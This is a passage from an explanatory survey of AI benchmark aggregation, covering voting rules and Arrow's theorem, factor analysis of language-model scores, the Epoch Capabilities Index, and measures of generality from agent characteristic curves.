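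*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps clone invariance but uses a game with three players. Two players each pick a model and earn the margin by which it outscores the other's model on the chosen task. The third player picks the task and earns the size of that margin, whichever model is ahead. This player therefore looks for tasks that separate the models, whereas the player who picks tasks in Nash averaging looks for ones on which the agents score badly.

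The rating comes from a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint probability distribution over the three choices, which may be coordinated. Under it, no player would expect to gain by committing in advance to one choice. A model's deviation rating is the average change in payoff for a player who commits to that model. It is never above zero, and a higher rating is better. A game can have many such equilibria, so the method looks for the one in which these commitments lower the payoff most. It minimises the largest possible gain, fixes it, and repeats the process with the rest. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings are unique, and that a model at least as good as another on every task never rates lower.

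Marris and colleagues tested the method on LiveBench, a benchmark for language models with 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. Four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each had a strength that the others lacked, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. They argue that, without further assumptions, it is better to group such models than to force an order on them. The tie is useful to someone choosing a model for a particular job, but less useful for comparing generality, because a model can join the top group through one distinctive strength as well as through wide competence.

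### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues replaced the numbers with rankings. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and then apply a voting rule. This removes the need to convert points, times and success rates to a common scale. A game with scores in the millions gets one vote, as does a game that ends in a win or a loss, though a tester can give an important task extra votes.

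Among voting rules, plurality counts only first places, while the Borda count awards points for every position. Condorcet methods compare the agents in pairs and choose the one that beats each of the others on a majority of tasks. With three or more agents, there may be no such winner. Suppose three agents finish in the order X, Y, Z on task 1; Y, Z, X on task 2; and Z, X, Y on task 3. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two of the three tasks.

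Lanctot and colleagues compare nine rules on three main properties:

- **Condorcet consistency:** an agent that beats every other in pairwise comparisons wins.
- **Clone consistency:** adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change the outcome.
- **Population consistency:** if two separate sets of tasks agree on a winner, the combined set agrees too.

No rule that picks a winner without using chance can have both the first and third properties. They favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which has all three because it returns each agent's probability of winning. It works much like Nash averaging, except that the game's payoffs are vote margins between pairs of agents. Copies of a task do count here, as extra votes.

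On the Atari results for eight agents, all nine rules put Rainbow first, although no two of the 54 games produced the same ranking. A3C, which was trained by a different kind of method from the others, had the rank that varied most between rules. It came second under plurality, because it had many first places, but fifth under the Borda count. Another test used 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. Two of the rules predicted the order of players in unseen games significantly better than Elo did, but Borda did significantly worse. This supports using some voting rules to summarize skill at one game, but it doesn't establish their value across different tasks.

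Voting doesn't help B. N scores higher on three of the four tasks, so it wins three votes to one. It would still win if its scores were 71, 71, 71 and 0, with a mean of 53, because a ranking doesn't show that N leads by one point on three tasks and trails by 70 on the fourth. Marris and colleagues name this loss of information as the main disadvantage of voting methods. It matters when the concern is a specialist's failures, because judging those requires knowing how large they are.

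### Arrow's theorem

A tester might hope that some better voting rule would avoid all these defects. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that there is a limit to what any such rule can do. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate the theorem for benchmarks. With tasks as the voters, it concerns rules that take one ranking of the agents from each task and produce an overall ranking. For at least three agents and two tasks, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

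- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the overall ranking covers all agents and contains no cycles, though it may contain ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every task ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders X and Y, and never on a third agent.
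- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task always decides the order of every pair it ranks strictly.

Pairwise majority voting violates the second condition because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates the fourth condition. Maximal lotteries return probabilities rather than a ranking, so they are not a counterexample, and the theorem applies to any procedure that turns those probabilities into a full ranking.

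Gordienko and colleagues found both defects in real results. They used data on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, from HELM, a project that records several measures for each language model. They treated measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length as voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two measures to one. When they searched over sets of three measures, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

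They then averaged each model's ranks, which is equivalent to the Borda count. On world history, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was the least accurate of the 16, but it was faster than Claude, which lowered Claude's rank on time by one. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 subjects. The study searched for such cases, so the counts show how many subjects the defects can arise in, but are little guide to how often they would affect an ordinary leaderboard.

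Some sets of results cause no trouble despite the theorem. Rainbow beat all its rivals under every rule, and with only two agents a majority vote is enough. Gordienko and colleagues argue that universal domain is an unreasonable demand for benchmarks, because real measures follow patterns. One such pattern is single-peakedness, where the models can be ordered along a line, such as from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting then produces no cycles. The pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, or about 41%.

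### What numerical scores add

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the scores themselves and not just rankings. N's mean of 75 and B's mean of 70 stay the same no matter who else takes the test, so a third agent can't reverse their order. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) connects this approach to the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1970 studied rules that combine numerical utilities instead of rankings.

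Numerical scores avoid the impossibility only if their scales are meaningful. If each task's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the overall ranking must not depend on how the tester sets them, the impossibility still holds. The arithmetic mean treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other. The geometric mean doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a real zero on every task, which is why the floor mattered so much for GPT-5. Human-normalised Atari scores lack such a zero because they set zero at random play, and an agent can do worse than that.

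Normalisation can also make the ranking of two agents depend on a third again. AgentBench divides each score by the average score on that task before combining the results. If N and B are the only agents, the task averages are 85, 85, 85 and 35. N's combined score is 0.88 and B's is 1.12, so B leads. Now add an agent that scores 0, 0, 0 and 100. If the tester recomputes the averages, all four become 56.7, and N leads B by 1.32 to 1.24. The third agent reverses the order of the other two even though it comes last with 0.44. Fixed reference points prevent this, but the ranking then depends on the tester's choice of points, as it did with the Atari records.

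### Diverse benchmarks are less stable

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examined how much such effects matter in practice. They distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which combine numerical scores, from ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, and apply Arrow's theorem to the ordinal kind. They measured diversity as how much the order of the models differs between tasks, and sensitivity as the effect of changes that ought to be irrelevant. Examples of such changes, listed in the accompanying software package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), are adding weak models and altering the metric in ways that shouldn't matter.

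Zhang and Hardt found that, across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, rankings were less stable on the more diverse ones. Numerical scores therefore don't guarantee stability, even though Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them. One reason is that when tasks rank the agents differently, the overall order depends on how the rule combines the results, so a small change can alter it. Reweighting can't change the order if every task ranks the agents the same way, but then the extra tasks add nothing to the ranking. Eighteen benchmarks can't show that every future one will follow this pattern, but a test of generality needs tasks on which different agents do well, and rankings were least stable on benchmarks of that kind.

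## Is there one general ability that a score could measure?

Agents that do well on one task may tend to do well on the others, in which case specialists like N are rare. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations a positive manifold. Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 for people taking mental tests, and later researchers found it across many populations and sets of tests.

The positive manifold is the best argument for a single score. If all the tasks partly measure the same ability, a score for that ability should also predict results on tasks outside the test, and the tester's choice of tasks shouldn't matter much. Research on people supports both predictions. General ability predicts job performance and educational attainment, and independently assembled sets of tests that seem to measure different things give nearly the same estimate of it. *The Rise and Fall of G in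 AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites correlations above 0.95 between such estimates.

### How factor analysis finds a common factor

Suppose many agents attempt four tasks, and their scores correlate as follows (1 is a perfect positive correlation and 0 is none):

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Task 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Task 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
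| Task 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce these correlations. Each task has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tasks equals the product of their loadings. The squared loading of task 1 is then

$$\frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

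which makes its loading 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the other tasks. These four numbers reproduce all six correlations in the table (for tasks 2 and 4, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), so one factor is enough. Real data never fit exactly, and a program searches for the loadings that come closest. A squared loading is the share of the variation in a task's scores that the factor explains. The average of the four is 57.5%.

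Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between agents. On the same invented table, the first component accounts for 67% of the variance, because it also includes some of the variation specific to single tasks, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### The evidence from language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with test results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of widely used benchmarks. Krakauer gathered published results for 39 models, only 19 of which had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation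 that tracks progress in AI, analyses the data behind its capability index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% | One general, one narrower |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% | One |
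| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% | One |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | Principal components | About half | One, and a borderline second |

In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. All 66 correlations between Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. If a thirteenth test were as closely related to the twelve as they are to each other, a plain average of the twelve standardised scores would correlate with it at about 0.84, which is a good reason to take the average seriously.

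The number of factors is less certain than the table suggests. Ilić and Gignac expected four group abilities beneath the general one, but that model failed, so they settled on a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) where Ilić found one general factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble suitable sets of tests for people, and AI systems may need different ones.

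### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the idea of one general ability to practical use. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks. Hardly any model has results on all of them, so a plain average would compare models on different tests. Epoch AI instead fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark, which one can write as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

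Here C is the ability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope means that scores rise faster around that point. The fitting procedure sets all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the known scores as closely as possible. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, so the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

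One version of GPT-5 mini, for example, has an ECI of 142. Epoch AI lists it at 78% on a set of mock contest problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.2 (an invented value), their difficulties would be about 136 and 149. A model with an ECI of 150 should then score about 95% on the contest problems and 54% on FrontierMath.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gives these values for models released up to July 2026:

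| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

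The order of the last four is uncertain because their scores are within 1.4 points of each other and each interval is about six points wide. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. All these models predate the flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

The index also agrees to some extent with an outside measure, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI reports that progress on both measures sped up in 2024, by 90% on the index but only 40% on time horizons.

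Epoch's principal component analysis found a second component that a single ability leaves out. It has positive weights on tests where a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". The component is barely larger than random data would produce, but Epoch takes it seriously because it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agents that write software. The index partly addresses such differences with separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics than its overall score would predict.

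### A factor belongs to a population

A common factor describes how agents differ from each other and gives no direct information about how evenly any one of them performs. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) separates the two by calling an agent general if it has similar success on a wide range of tasks. By this definition, an agent that fails every task is general but not capable. A correlation between tasks, by contrast, depends on the whole population of agents tested.

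Task scores can correlate perfectly across agents even when every agent performs unevenly. Suppose three agents score 40, 40, 40 and 4 on the four tasks; 70, 70, 70 and 7; and 100, 100, 100 and 10. Every correlation is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variance, but each agent nearly fails task 4, and the best of them closely resembles N. Conversely, in a population of agents like B, whose scores all vary randomly within a point or two of 70, each agent performs very evenly, but the correlations are close to zero and there is no common factor.

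Correlations between tasks ignore the average score on each task, so factor analysis cannot detect a weakness that all the agents share. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, a gap that no factor analysis of those two models could have revealed. Measuring the generality of a single agent requires a different tool, such as an agent characteristic curve, which plots the agent's success against task difficulty.

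### Do correlations weaken among the ablest agents?

Spearman also noticed that the general factor seemed to matter less among abler people. In one comparison, test results correlated at 0.78 on average in a low-ability group but at only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. He likened this to diminishing returns in economics, since someone with plenty of general ability gains less from a little more of it. Researchers now call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and they still dispute whether it is real. Abler people may find the tests too easy to need much general ability, and their scores may vary less, which leaves less for any factor to explain. If the law held for AI, a single score would describe agents less well as they improved.

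Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in results from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, whose entrants had to play games that were new to them. His data covered 23 programs on 245 tasks, with each task being one of five levels in one of 49 games. The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and 58% of the 29,890 correlations were positive. With correlations this low, an average over all 245 tasks would correlate at only about 0.32 with another similar task, compared with 0.84 for the twelve language-model tests. He concluded that even the best programs were not really general-purpose players.

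He then sorted the programs by average score and compared groups of different ability. The correlations did not clearly fall among the more able groups. When he matched more able groups with harder tasks, measuring difficulty by the programs' failure rates, the correlations rose slightly in some comparisons. The five best programs had an average correlation of about 0.13 on the 53 hardest tasks.

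His other experiment used 400 randomly generated programs in 256 tiny worlds. Each world was a ring of 21 cells containing zeros and ones, with a fixed rule that updated every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A program moved around the ring, could change the cell it occupied, and earned reward for having ones nearby. The average correlation between worlds was 0.125. Hernández-Orallo suspected that this correlation came from the shared reward, because a program that kept writing ones would do well in many worlds. He therefore reversed the goal in half of the worlds, so that zeros earned the reward, and let the programs observe their rewards. With these changes and 256 programs, the average correlation fell to 0.004.

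One factor explained 22% of the variance in the video games, 16% in the original worlds and 1% in the version with reversed goals. In the original worlds, correlations were slightly weaker among more able agents, but the groups' different spreads of ability explained the difference. He found no support for Spearman's law. He suggests that the reverse might hold for AI, with correlations growing as agents become more able, but says that two studies of such weak agents can't establish this.

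Krakauer's results for language models look more like Spearman's law. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. However, four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Recent models also cluster near the top of older benchmarks, which reduces the variation in their scores, as critics suspected had happened in the human data.

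Removing the first component from the five-benchmark data would leave correlations that average about −0.25, whether or not the models specialise. This is because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. The ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven are negative. Krakauer sees further signs of specialisation in them, but the removal alone would produce an average of this size.

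### What else could produce a common factor?

A strong factor doesn't have to come from a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that it can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 on average and correlate at about 0.6, although there is no general ability.

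Benchmarks can also overlap more obviously, by testing similar material. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests are parts of MMLU, and the three that cover general knowledge correlate with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated their factor. They also point out that none of the twelve measures spatial ability. Adding tasks with very different content and formats would show how much of the factor depends on the overlap.

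Greater scale may also raise every score together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Larger models may have more of a single ability, but the same correlation would appear if extra computing power improved many separate skills. Scores also rise together in samples that cover several years, because old models do badly on almost everything and new ones do well. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own benchmarks, which have a median rank correlation of 0.73.

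Krakauer tried to correct for time by subtracting a straight-line trend from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains only part of that share. But this correction doesn't remove differences in scale between models of the same period. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B, but on Krakauer's general factor, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scores 58 and Llama 2 scores 0. A stricter test would compare models trained with similar computing power at about the same time. If the correlations between benchmarks disappeared, scale would be the likely explanation for them.

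Most language models also learn from overlapping internet text by similar methods, and the factor might reflect this shared training. The video-game programs used more varied methods and had hardly any common factor, although their tasks also differed from language tests. Researchers could test this explanation by training models on deliberately different data, or by giving the same tasks to systems that work on other principles.

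Scores on different benchmarks may also rise together because of what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs results on apparently unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers work on each skill separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on software agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

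Epoch proposes testing models on an unusual benchmark that none of them was trained on and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell what would be unusual for it. A more direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model further on a single field, then compare the copies in other fields. Broad gains would favour the deep explanation, while gains in the trained field alone would favour the contingent one.

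Until such experiments separate these explanations, the ECI is most reliable for comparing similar models over time. Current language models are trained in broadly similar ways for similar purposes, so the common factor probably means much the same thing for all of them. The 36-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 reflects a broad improvement on benchmarks whichever explanation is right. Small gaps are less reliable, partly because some developers optimise for particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI warns may inflate their models' scores. The index is also a poor guide to other kinds of system. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

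Claims about the speed of progress also assume that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that a scale can put systems in roughly the right order without having equal steps. The ECI's steps are equal only under the logistic curve that Epoch chose. If someone stretched the upper half of the scale and changed the curves to match, every predicted benchmark score would stay the same and the models would keep their order, but progress would appear to have sped up.

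## Can generality be measured separately from average performance?

An average shows how often an agent fails. An agent characteristic curve, which plots its success rate against task difficulty, also shows whether it fails on hard tasks or easy ones.

Suppose two hypothetical agents, Step and Flat, attempt a large set of tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Step succeeds on every task up to difficulty 5 and fails every harder one. Flat succeeds on half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both average 50%, but a user who keeps to easy tasks can rely only on Step. Flat fails half of those tasks too, perhaps because it can't do some kinds of task even in their simplest form.

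### A formula for generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this contrast into two measures. With ψ(h) for the agent's success rate at difficulty h, capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

Step and Flat both have a capability of 5. Capability differs from the mean score because it weights every difficulty level equally, regardless of how many tasks the tester has at that level.

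Generality, Γ, is the inverse of the curve's spread, S:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\, dh \;-\; \Psi^2}\,, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

The integral is larger when the agent succeeds at higher difficulties. For a given capability, it is smallest when all the agent's successes are on the easiest tasks. Step's integral is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Flat's integral is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. An agent that reverses Step, failing everything up to difficulty 5 and solving everything above it, has a spread of 7.1 and a generality of 0.14, the lowest possible for that capability and range.

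A normalised version removes the unit of difficulty and runs from 1 for Step, through 0 for Flat, to −1 for the reversed agent. The printed formula takes the square root of a negative number for any agent with less spread than Flat, so a signed root must be intended.

This formula corrects a flaw in an earlier one. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) added up the variance of an agent's results at each difficulty and took the inverse. The reversed agent's results don't vary at any single difficulty, so the earlier formula gives it infinite generality.

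The 2021 measure can separate N from B if the tester knows the difficulty of each test item, but the same scores can give the opposite result if the tester assigns difficulty only to whole tasks. Suppose each of the four tasks has items spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. N solves every item in three tasks and none in task 4, while B solves the easiest 70% in each. When the tester pools the items, N's success rate is 75% at every difficulty, while B solves everything up to difficulty 7 and nothing above it. N has slightly more capability (7.5 to 7), but B is perfectly general and N's normalised generality is 0. If the tester instead gives each task a single difficulty and ranks task 4 as the hardest, N is perfectly general because it fails only the hardest task, while B scores 70% at every difficulty.

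Generality also means little without capability. An agent that fails every task has a spread of 0, so it counts as infinitely general here. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect only up to 2. Both are infinitely general, but the first solves everything the second solves and more. If every agent in a population were infinitely general, capability alone would describe each one completely, and a single score would be enough.

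### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to a wide range of existing results:

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
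| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Atari | AI systems and a human | Subjects' own ranks | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| General video games | 23 programs | Subjects' own ranks | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical cognition | 53 orangutans | Subjects' own ranks | 0.74 | 0.13 |

On the letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed their pattern but failed simple series that followed another. In the mazes, about 13% of the participants did worse on easy items than on hard ones. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the maze results, so a study of the population's common factor would have missed that some participants were very general.

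People tended to be more general than other animals and AI systems, but on one test built for reinforcement learning, simple learning programs had about the same capability as people and higher generality. The researchers also found little sign that generality falls as capability rises, as an equivalent of Spearman's law would predict. The correlation of 0.92 for object recognition is weak evidence that generality rises with capability, because it rests on eight groups and a narrow range of difficulties. The researchers warn that the set-up may have produced it.

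### The choice of difficulty scale

All these figures depend on how the tester defines difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested this with 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. One definition called a flower difficult if many of its ten nearest neighbours belonged to other species. The other measured difficulty by the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. Switching from the first definition to the second changed which program was most capable and which was most general, and moved the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11.

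A low generality score may reflect a poor difficulty scale instead of an uneven agent. For example, the rats' results hardly depended on how many odours they had to remember. The measure can't show whether each rat's memory was erratic or the number of odours is a bad guide to how hard the task is for a rat.

Difficulty scales taken from the subjects' own results have the opposite problem. In the last three rows of the table, an item is harder the more of the field an agent must outdo on a game. An agent that passes a high threshold on a game must also pass the lower ones, so its curve is bound to fall. If an agent's ranks were random, it would outdo at least a share h of the field with probability 1 − h, and its curve would be a straight line from 1 down to 0. Its capability would then be 1/2, its spread √(1/12) and its normalised generality about 0.82. The averages in those three rows are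 close to this figure or below it, so on this simple model they are no evidence of generality. That fits the weak correlations between the video games in Hernández-Orallo's earlier study.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also had to estimate difficulty from the agents' results on Atari games. Tennis ranked as the hardest game, yet weaker agents passed it more often than stronger ones. This is possibly because a player who never serves avoids losing many points. They acknowledge that adding agents to such an analysis can change the measured generality of the existing ones.

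### Can a mean identify an agent?

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) uses the characteristic curve to argue that evaluation should focus on generality and drop the idea of intelligence. Its central argument is that two models can have the same mean but different curves, since one may fail only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. Any rule based on the mean alone gives both the same score, so that score can't be used to predict how each will do when the mix of difficulties changes. For example, if a user sets only tasks below difficulty 5, Step's success rate rises from 50% to 100%, while Flat's stays at 50%.

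However, the argument applies to any short summary, including the shape of the curve. Two agents can have identical curves even though one fails every spatial task and the other fails every verbal one. Dhar and colleagues claim that measures based on the curve stay stable when the distribution of tasks shifts, but this is true only for shifts in difficulty. If the new tasks are mostly spatial, the first agent's curve falls sharply.

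Their formulas are weaker than the argument. They first define generality as expected performance over the task distribution, which is itself a mean. Later they define it as 1/S, with a new formula for the spread:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. Dhar and colleagues say they follow Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but this formula behaves differently. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty c gets a squared spread of c³/12 instead of 0, so its generality falls as its capability rises. An agent that solves only the tasks between difficulties 4 and 5 counts as about eleven times as general as Step.

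Dhar and colleagues also offer a theorem in favour of testing on many tasks. They claim that with n tasks and m examples of each, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But their derivation also includes an error term of about 1/√n from the choice of tasks, which more examples per task can't reduce. With only four tasks, this term stays the same even if each task has a million questions.

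### Sixty-eight agents in an arena

A single axis of difficulty doesn't show why an agent failed. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) instead used several measurable features of each task. Its data came from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which agents acted in a simulated three-dimensional arena. The competition's designers adapted nearly all of its 300 tasks from research on animal cognition. Burnell and colleagues analysed how 68 agents did on 99 of the simplest tasks, where an agent only had to reach a reward in open space.

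For each task they recorded three features that should affect difficulty: the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. They also recorded two that should not, the reward's colour and whether it was on the left or the right. They then plotted reward size against distance on a grid for each agent and shaded each cell by the agent's success rate.

Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar overall success rates but very different patterns of failure. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, so a user would know when to trust it. Sparklemotion's failures were scattered across the whole range of reward sizes and distances. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru may therefore be the better agent to deploy.

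Some of Sparklemotion's apparent randomness arose because this grid didn't show which side the reward was on. Sparklemotion did much better with the reward on one side than on the other (the left was better according to the main text, the right according to the appendix). A user who knew this could have predicted its failures more accurately. An agent that looks unpredictable may therefore be a specialist in some feature that the tester left off the grid.

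Burnell and colleagues use an example to show why a success rate is a poor measure of ability. An agent reaches the reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. The testers then add 1,000 easy trials with the reward directly in front of it. If the agent passes them all, its success rate rises from 50% to 95%, but it navigates no better than before. They propose averaging the success rates of all grid cells that contain at least one trial, so that extra trials in a cell that already has plenty make no difference.

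This protection fails when the easy trials fall in a cell that previously had none. If ten cells average 50% and the agent succeeds on every trial in the eleventh, the new measure rises to about 55%. The choice of cells also still determines how much weight each trial gets. In the competition data, the cell average and the plain success rate correlated at 0.96, so ranking the agents by the new measure would have given broadly the same order.

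The features were more useful for prediction. Burnell and colleagues set aside a quarter of the results and tried to predict whether each was a success or a failure. Predictions based on each agent's average were wrong 33.6% of the time. A decision-tree model that also used all the features was wrong 19.7% of the time, and one with only the three relevant features was wrong 20.6% of the time. The 33.6% figure exaggerates the gain, because they seem to have drawn those predictions at random in proportion to each agent's success rate, instead of always predicting the agent's more common result. The mean squared error, which compares the predicted probabilities directly with the results, fell by less, from 17.6% to 14.8%.

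### Profiles built from the demands of a task

Distance and reward size don't apply to a question about chemistry. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces scales that apply to any written task. Its test battery, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each question is rated on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above.

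Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

A written rubric describes every level of each scale and gives three sample questions. A question about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to the whole battery and produced 289,944 ratings. To check these, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, which Zhou and colleagues call an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another.

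To build a model's capability profile, they take one scale at a time. At each level, they keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a failure on a science question, for example, is less likely to come from difficult logic. They plot the success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

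Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

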